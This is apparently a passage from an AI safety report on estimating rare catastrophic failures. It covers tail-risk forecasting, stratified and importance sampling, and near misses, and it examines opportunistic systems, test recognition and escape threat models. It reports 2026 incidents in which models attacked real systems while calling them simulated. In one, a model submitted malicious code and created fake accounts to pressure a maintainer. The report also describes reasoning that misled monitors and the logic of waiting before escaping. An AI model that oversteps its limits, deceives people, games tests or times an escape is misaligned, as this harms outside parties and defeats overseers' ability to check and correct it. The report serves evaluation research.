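Waymo's large overall record did not show how its cars would behave at freeway construction closures. If, for illustration, one in every 10,000 of its miles passed such a closure, the 271 million miles would include only about 27,000 relevant ones. Even if all of those had been clean, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 1 in 9,000 such miles. An AI model with a billion clean conversations could have an equally short record in the few situations where a catastrophe is possible.

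The suspension also supports the case for staged deployment. The failures were a visible warning, and the DMV could take Waymo's cars off one kind of road while they kept carrying passengers on city streets. But Waymo had already taken corrective steps after similar incidents on May 18, and its cars still entered closures. In Bishop's terms, *f* was less than 1. Waymo got another attempt because the first failures had not been catastrophic.

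## Can rare failures be forecast without waiting for them?

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of complying if asked again. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests, but when the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 percent produced at least one harmful answer. A test that records one answer per request therefore doesn't show how likely each request is to cause a failure. Several groups have used this information to forecast failures they have not yet seen.

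### Extending the trend in the worst requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that an answer to it shows a given bad behaviour. The highest elicitation probability in a sample usually rises with the number of requests, because a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually effective one. The researchers found that this maximum grows at a fairly predictable pace, so a developer can measure the trend in a small test and extend it to the number of requests expected in a full release.

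They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises with *p*. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line at high scores:

log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

The researchers fit *a* (which is negative) and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score *Q* that one request in *n* exceeds, they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve:

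*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

Converting back gives an elicitation probability of e^(−e^(−*Q*)).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 1 in 10,000. A line through those two points has *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −19.5, and gives these forecasts:

| One request in | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
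|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | forecast |

If the line holds, a little over 1 in a million requests will produce the bad behaviour. Recording one answer to each of the 1,000 test requests would have had only about a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

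Jones and colleagues tested the method on misuse by having a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude and forecast too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the straight-line method. Larger tests improved the forecasts, and with 900 requests and a hundredfold extrapolation, 86 percent were within a factor of 10.

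To save computing time, these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key term. In some cases, no request in the test succeeded at least half the time, but one in the larger set did. The method predicted three-quarters of these cases.

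The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 107 two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, using 100,000 variations of its standing instructions. Their forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the misaligned option were off by 5 percentage points on average. When none of the instructions in the test had made the model more likely than not to choose that option, the average error was 14 points, only slightly better than the simpler method's 18. Answers to two-choice questions may also differ from what a model does when it can act freely.

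None of the forecasts went beyond about three orders of magnitude, and the larger sets were still small enough to test directly. The test requests and the "deployment" requests also came from the same source, but real users and attackers change what they ask.

### Why the line can break

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. They measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and made each forecast from 44 prompts. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246. The shortfall did not rise or fall steadily with model size, so a developer couldn't predict it for one model from a smaller one. For several other measures, such as reply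 length, the forecasts tended to be too high.

A forecast can be much too low if the test misses a rare kind of request. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87 percent chance of containing no such attack, while a deployment of 891 has a 94 percent chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line fitted to it describes only the milder prompts. A better formula wouldn't help if behaviour on the common prompts carries little information about behaviour on the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two populations of requests can be almost identical overall and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough.

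Their remedy changes the model instead of the formula. They trained a small model so that its highest scores followed a straight line, which cut the squared forecast error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60. This training needs a large sample of the kinds of requests the model will receive in use, which is hard to collect for a new type of system. It can also make the score a worse measure of safety. In one set of runs on the toxic prompts, the forecasts improved even though the models' replies had collapsed, mostly into asterisks.

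Angell and colleagues had more success forecasting the worst case among requests they had not tested. However, they randomly divided 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests between the test set and the larger set, so the test set included another rewording of nearly every request in the larger set.

### Testing risky situations more often

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations probably wouldn't appear in a deployment simulation of 1 million. They suggest stratified sampling as a future improvement. The developer would divide conversations into groups, heavily over-represent the risky group in the replay, and then weight each group's failure rate by its share of real use.

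Suppose that the 1-in-10-million failure occurs only when an agent has access to a company's live database. That is true of 1 in every 10,000 conversations, and the agent fails in 1 in 1,000 of those. A million conversations chosen at random would include about 100 with database access, and would have about a 10 percent chance of showing the failure. If the developer instead uses 100,000 of its million replays on conversations with database access, it can expect this result:

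| Conversations | Share of real use | Replays | Failures | Contribution to the overall rate, per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With database access | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 1.0 (95% interval 0.8 to 1.2) |
| All others | the rest | 900,000 | 0 | 0 (upper limit 33) |

The developer now has a good estimate of a rate that it would probably have missed. It needs a record of about a billion conversations to find 100,000 different ones with database access. A service with 100 million conversations a day collects that many in ten days.

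The last row shows a limit of the method. By the rule of three, 900,000 clean replays rule out only failure rates above 1 in 300,000 among the other conversations, and a rate just below that would make the overall rate far higher than the estimate. The developer can put the overall rate at about 1 in 10 million only if it has other reasons to believe that the failure needs database access. Stratified sampling gives precise results for dangers the developer already knows about, but hardly any information about the rest. It also needs examples of the risky situations, and Williams and colleagues warn that old conversations may not contain them when a model has new abilities.

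A program can also learn which situations are risky. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% of its value takes 10 million random samples. Its method looks for the kinds of input on which a model tends to fail and samples those more heavily, which requires far fewer samples. But the program has to find some failures before it can learn from them, so it may never discover the rarest kind.

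### Borrowing failures from an unsafe copy

Importance sampling applies the same idea to single answers. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity in a direction that makes harmful answers more likely. They drew answers from the unsafe version and gave each harmful one a weight to correct for how much more likely the change had made it:

estimated risk = (1/*k*) × Σ [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

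Here *k* is the number of answers, *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the probabilities that the original and the unsafe model would give answer *x*, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe model are harmful, and each was 2,000 times as likely under the unsafe model as under the original. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/2,000 of a case, so together they count as 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives a risk of 1 in 10,000. Drawing 500 answers from the original model would have produced no harmful answer about 95 percent of the time.

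The estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match those from ordinary sampling. The researchers checked them against 10,000 ordinary answers per request, so the accuracy of estimates far below 1 in 10,000 remains untested. The unsafe version must also be able to give every harmful answer that the original can give. If the original sometimes causes harm by subtle deception but the unsafe version is openly abusive, samples from the unsafe version will contain almost no deception, and the estimate will usually be too low.

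A good estimate for one request may also be a poor guide to the risk from a similar one. In the study, rewording one request raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19 percent. A developer therefore has to sample requests as well as answers, and the number of possible requests is enormous. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, and so estimates their probability as zero.

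Some researchers approach a rare failure through a series of milder ones. For example, a probability of 1 in a million can be split into six steps that each have a probability of 1 in 10. At each step, the developer keeps the tenth of cases that came closest to the failure and generates new variations on them. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate how often 12 models write extremely long replies, in some cases with as few as 200 queries. They built their prompts from random numbers and say that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) gives extra continuations to half-written replies that seem to be heading for the rare event. It describes the field as still at an early stage.

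Reply length suits this approach because a reply has to reach 1,000 words before it can reach 10,000. But a catastrophe may have no intermediate stages that a grader could recognise. For agents, deliberately causing many severe failures may also do harm even during a test, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out.

### Near misses

A developer can also count the failures that nearly caused serious harm. In 1931 the American safety engineer Herbert Heinrich estimated that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. He was describing accidents of the same kind. If a loose stair carpet trips 330 people, most will be unhurt and one may break a hip. Fixing the carpet prevents both outcomes, but it does not prevent a gas explosion. Many companies misread Heinrich's estimate to mean that reducing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion, whatever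 their causes.

Research on British railways gives some support to the idea that near misses and more serious incidents have common causes. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) compared the causes of near misses, incidents with damage, and incidents with injuries or deaths. Only 3 of the 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency across the three levels. The study covers causes in one industry and doesn't provide a fixed ratio of near misses to deaths.

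The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City in March 2005, which killed 15 people, shows why it matters which near misses a company tracks. An independent panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that its refineries were safe. Slips and cuts have different causes from the overfilling of a tower with flammable liquid, which led to the explosion. The same unit had released flammable vapour several times before without a disaster. Those releases were a better warning because they shared a cause with the explosion, but BP paid more attention to the injury rate.

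An AI developer has the same choice to make. The rate of rude replies is easy to measure but probably has little to do with whether an agent will copy itself to outside computers. Harmless escapes from a sandbox are much more relevant. Suppose that agents escape in 50 of every million tasks, and that an escape becomes a disaster only if an automated monitor and a human reviewer both miss it, which each does 3 percent of the time. If they miss escapes independently, about 1 in 22 million tasks will end in disaster. But an agent that hides its escape from the monitor may hide it from the reviewer too. If the reviewer misses every escape that the monitor misses, the rate rises to about 1 in 670,000. The developer can estimate how often agents escape by counting escapes, but this gives almost no information about how often both safeguards fail together.

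### What the methods assume about a new architecture

Importance sampling over the answers to a fixed request needs the weakest assumptions about generalisation, because the developer runs the new system itself and calculates the weights from the probabilities of the answers. The system must still provide those probabilities. An ordinary language model produces them word by word, but a diffusion language model fills in many words at once and doesn't provide them as directly.

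The other methods rely on assumptions about how the system behaves in situations the developer hasn't observed. Extrapolation assumes that the trend among milder requests continues to the worst ones. Stratified sampling assumes that serious failures are confined to the groups on the developer's list, which probably comes from the failures of earlier systems. A forecast from near misses assumes that the new system's small and large failures have a common cause. Experience with transformers may not support these assumptions for a different design.

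Staged deployment can test some of these claims. Before each stage, the developer can forecast the highest elicitation probability in that stage, then compare it with the result. Jones and colleagues suggest using their method this way during deployment to estimate how much longer a system can run at low risk. A line that has held through three tenfold expansions is a better guide to the fourth than an untested one. It can still fail if the fourth includes a kind of request too rare to have appeared in the earlier stages. The forecasts also assume that failures depend on the request and on chance, not on whether the system expects to gain from misbehaving at that moment.

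## What if the system behaves differently when little is at stake?

So far, this report has treated failure as a matter of chance. Each conversation or task carries a small risk, and a developer who watches enough of them will learn how large it is. But some failures can happen only when the system has the opportunity. Suppose an agent would move money out of a company's account if nobody checked its transfers. In a trial where it only reads invoices, its failure rate would be zero however long the trial ran.

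In that example the developer knows that the trial gave the agent no access to payments, and it can start a new count when it grants access. A system is harder to assess if it could misbehave from the first day but does so only when it is likely to succeed or when the gain is large. Its list of permissions doesn't show how likely success must be, or how large the gain, before it misbehaves. A system can behave this way without a secret plan. If training penalises only the misbehaviour that graders notice, the system may learn to behave well only where someone would notice.

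### A clean record that leaves the odds unchanged

Suppose an assessor considers two hypotheses about a new system. If it is safe, it never causes a catastrophe. If it is opportunistic, it causes one when it gets a good opportunity and never otherwise. The assessor thinks the system is 10 percent likely to be opportunistic, which is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a clean release:

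odds after = odds before × Pr(clean record | opportunistic) / Pr(clean record | safe)

If the limited release contains no good opportunity, both probabilities are 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 9 whether there are a thousand conversations or a billion. If the assessor had instead suspected a system that fails at random once in 10 million conversations, a billion clean ones would have multiplied the odds by e^(−100), practically zero.

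An assessor who suspects both random failure and opportunism will become more confident that the system is safe, but only up to a point. Suppose the system is 80 percent likely to be safe, 15 percent likely to fail at random once in 10,000 conversations, and 5 percent likely to be opportunistic. After 100,000 clean conversations, random failure at that rate is almost ruled out. The probability that the system is safe rises to 94 percent, and the probability that it is opportunistic rises to 5.9 percent. More clean conversations won't change either figure.

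A clean record regains some value if an opportunistic system makes mistakes. It might take a harmless conversation for a good opportunity and misbehave where monitors can see it. Starting again from 10 percent, the table shows the effect of a million clean conversations:

| How often an opportunistic system would act by mistake | Probability that the system is opportunistic, after a million clean conversations |
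|---|---|
| Never | 10% |
| 1 in 10 million conversations | 9.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0005% |

The same record can therefore be nearly conclusive or worthless, depending on how well an opportunistic system can judge its situation. Nobody has measured that for a new architecture. More capable systems will probably judge it better, so the record becomes weaker evidence as the possible harm grows.

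### Tests that are dangerous or uninformative

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in Science by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues for regulation because of this problem. It concerns long-term planning agents, which choose plans by how well they serve a goal over a long period. People who can switch such an agent off or withhold its reward are an obstacle to its goal, so it has an incentive to remove their control if it can.

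Testing whether a sufficiently capable agent would escape is either dangerous or uninformative, because testers have to give it an opportunity to do so. If the opportunity is real, an agent that fails the test may have escaped. If it is fake, the agent may realise this and behave well, so a pass shows only how it behaves when it has nothing to gain. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary of the article from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, gives its conclusion that governments should not permit developers to build such agents and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

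Testers can give an agent an opportunity to misbehave that is fake but convincing, or one that is real but small. Each stage of a limited release offers small real opportunities, so it can catch an agent that is impatient or overconfident.

Whether a competent agent would take a small opportunity depends on what it could gain by waiting. Waiting is better if its chance of success after a wide release, multiplied by the chance that it will still be in use by then, is greater than its chance of success now. If it has a 1 percent chance of success now and a 30 percent chance after a wide release, it does better to wait unless its chance of still being in use is below about 3 percent. Plans to replace the model within months usually wouldn't push the agent to act early, because a wide release tends to come well before the replacement.

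### The first attempt that has to succeed

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that safety methods must work the first time they are used on an AI system strong enough to overpower people, even though developers could test them only on weaker systems. Engineers usually learn to make things safe by watching them fail. People can survive and study a weaker system's failures, but a stronger system's failure may leave nobody able to try again. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test at length on the ground but can rarely repair in flight.

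Adding more stages doesn't remove the problem, because every stage that people can still reverse comes before the critical attempt, and until then the system would have reason to behave well whatever its goals.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, answered an earlier version of the argument in 2022. He accepted that some attempts have to work the first time, but argued that people can still learn useful things from earlier experiments and failures. If each system is only a little more capable than the last, developers will see a mild form of each problem before the severe one. OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment relies on the same expectation.

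Behaviour can change suddenly even when ability improves gradually. Suppose an attempt to escape control would succeed 1 percent of the time for one system, 5 percent for the next and 30 percent for the one after. If each system would try only when its chance of success is above 20 percent, the first two will look safe, and nothing in their records will show that the third would try to escape. A new architecture may also bring a larger jump in ability than usual.

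Christiano's side can reply that real systems won't judge their chances so well. Some will try too early and fail where people can see it, which will serve as a warning. This is plausible, and the clean record in the table above had value because of the same kind of mistake.

When a model visibly misbehaves, developers turn the failure into a new test and train the model until it passes. The training may remove the cause, or it may teach the model to recognise when it has to behave. Observed misbehaviour falls towards zero either way, so the drop doesn't show which happened. Developers may also continue despite a known fault if the model is otherwise very useful.

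### Can a model tell a test from real use?

Defenders of staged deployment also reply that a limited release is real use, so the system has no test to recognise. Williams and colleagues provide the best measurements of how much difference this makes. They gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. They also used monitors to search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how overseers will check or score the work.

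| Source of the transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, a private question set | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

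The detector mostly relied on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In the real conversations it mislabelled as tests, users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Graders also judged that reasoning about the test affected the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in replays.

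Suppose a system misbehaves only when it sees no sign of a test. If it were as good at spotting tests as this detector, it could misbehave in at most 11 of every 1,000 traditional test tasks, compared with about 946 of every 1,000 real conversations. A limited release would reveal the misbehavior almost immediately, and deployment simulation would probably reveal it before release.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had a fault of this kind. Their software detected the laboratory emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. The excess pollution occurred on ordinary journeys, so researchers were able to find it by measuring exhaust on the road.

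Volkswagen's software misbehaved on ordinary journeys, but an AI system that misbehaves only when much is at stake would behave well in tests and in most real use. It could do this without recognising tests, if it could tell that a request for a recipe, say, gave it nothing to gain by misbehaving. Williams and colleagues show that replayed chats look about as real to GPT-5.2 as real chats do. This is good evidence that replay doesn't distort the rates of common misbehaviour, but it isn't evidence of how a system would act when given opportunities that neither the replayed nor the real chats contain.

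The measurements also have more specific limits. The detector measures what GPT-5.2 could recognise when asked directly, which is more than it wrote down while working and may be more than it detected unprompted. It labelled real and replayed chats as tests at nearly the same rate, so it couldn't separate them, but another detector might find other clues. The comparison covers only chats, and agents' tasks are harder to imitate. A system may recognise even a real limited release, for instance by searching the web and finding no mention of its own launch.

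### Models that treated real systems as simulated

In several incidents in 2026, models acted on real targets while describing them as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases, involving seven test runs, in which Claude models gained access to outside companies' systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

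In July, Anthropic described the incidents it had found by then as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that the internet around them was a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement and said it had relied too much on what the models claimed to believe. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, had seen strong evidence that its surroundings were real. Separate copies of it were much more likely to recognise a real system when researchers showed them the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the task. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task.

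Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight, and no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. Nothing suggests that the models were waiting for a better moment, which supports the view that weaker systems fail visibly first. After finding the four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, but such a search can't reveal a model that behaves well while it waits. There is also weak evidence against the view that weaker systems fail visibly first, because in follow-up questioning Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

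A separate incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and with some safety filters turned off. In one run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that the attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's finding on concealment covers only its own four incidents, not this one, in which the model plainly tried to deceive the maintainer.

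In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's stated belief explained what it did. They summarised the record of the run up to just before the model submitted its code, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued from there for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses in place of the internet.

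With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked under conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

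These models behaved badly while saying that little was at stake, which is the opposite of a system that behaves well until the stakes rise. If such statements reliably determined behaviour, tests would overestimate misbehaviour in real use, and a developer could correct for that. The replay doesn't support such a correction, because changing what Mythos 5 said about the stakes didn't change what it did. It also shows that a model's answers in conversation can be a poor predictor of how it acts in a long task. A developer who first releases a system for chat could therefore collect a long record of sound judgements that is of little use in predicting how the same system will behave as an agent.

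The models' explanations can also mislead monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews activity afterwards, flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 percent when it couldn't. With the reasoning, the monitor treated the activity as allowed because the model had claimed that everything was simulated. But in another of the incidents, the monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm in its reasoning.

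### Equal records with different causes

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. They measured how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and read its reasoning to find out why it otherwise stopped:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical barriers |
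| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical barriers |

GPT-5.5's results illustrate a fairly simple form of failure that depends on opportunity. It has the same clean record as Opus 5.5, but it mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be difficult, for reasons such as trouble getting an account. If the attack became easier, or the model more capable, its rate could rise from zero without any change in its attitude to harm.

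The good results of the newer Claude models are hard to interpret because these models showed much more awareness of being tested than Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, and identified the exercise as one 45 percent of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the fall from 60 percent to nearly zero reflects better alignment. Astra's result is also doubtful, because in 89 percent of runs it correctly said that its tools' responses were fabricated. UK AISI still advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation, because models can think this when they aren't in one.

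The same caution applies to earlier favorable results. UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested. When sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic has some evidence that the improvement is real. On a measure of biased reasoning that runs from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged under 2. Anthropic hadn't been tracking this behaviour closely before the incidents, so it couldn't have trained the models to do well on this measure. In a more direct comparison, researchers continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with more exercises in respecting limits. Its average score fell from 5.2 to 2.8, compared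 with 4.1 for the released model. This suggests that training can reduce the cause as well as the symptom, although all the scores come from simulated scenarios, which the newer models may be better at recognising.

The results also depend on the scenario researchers choose. In Anthropic's reconstruction of its most serious incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 31 and 33 percent of runs. Anthropic used a broader definition of harm than UK AISI did, and its auditing model tried to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer who had seen only UK AISI's figures of 1 and 0.3 percent might have thought the problem was almost gone.

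Developers can also lose some of the benefit of this training without noticing. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for giving up when it couldn't finish a task within the rules. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers removing the exercises a mistake.

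If a new architecture left no readable reasoning, researchers could still count how often the system attacked, but they could no longer record why it did or didn't. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 would then look equally safe until one of them was given an easier target.
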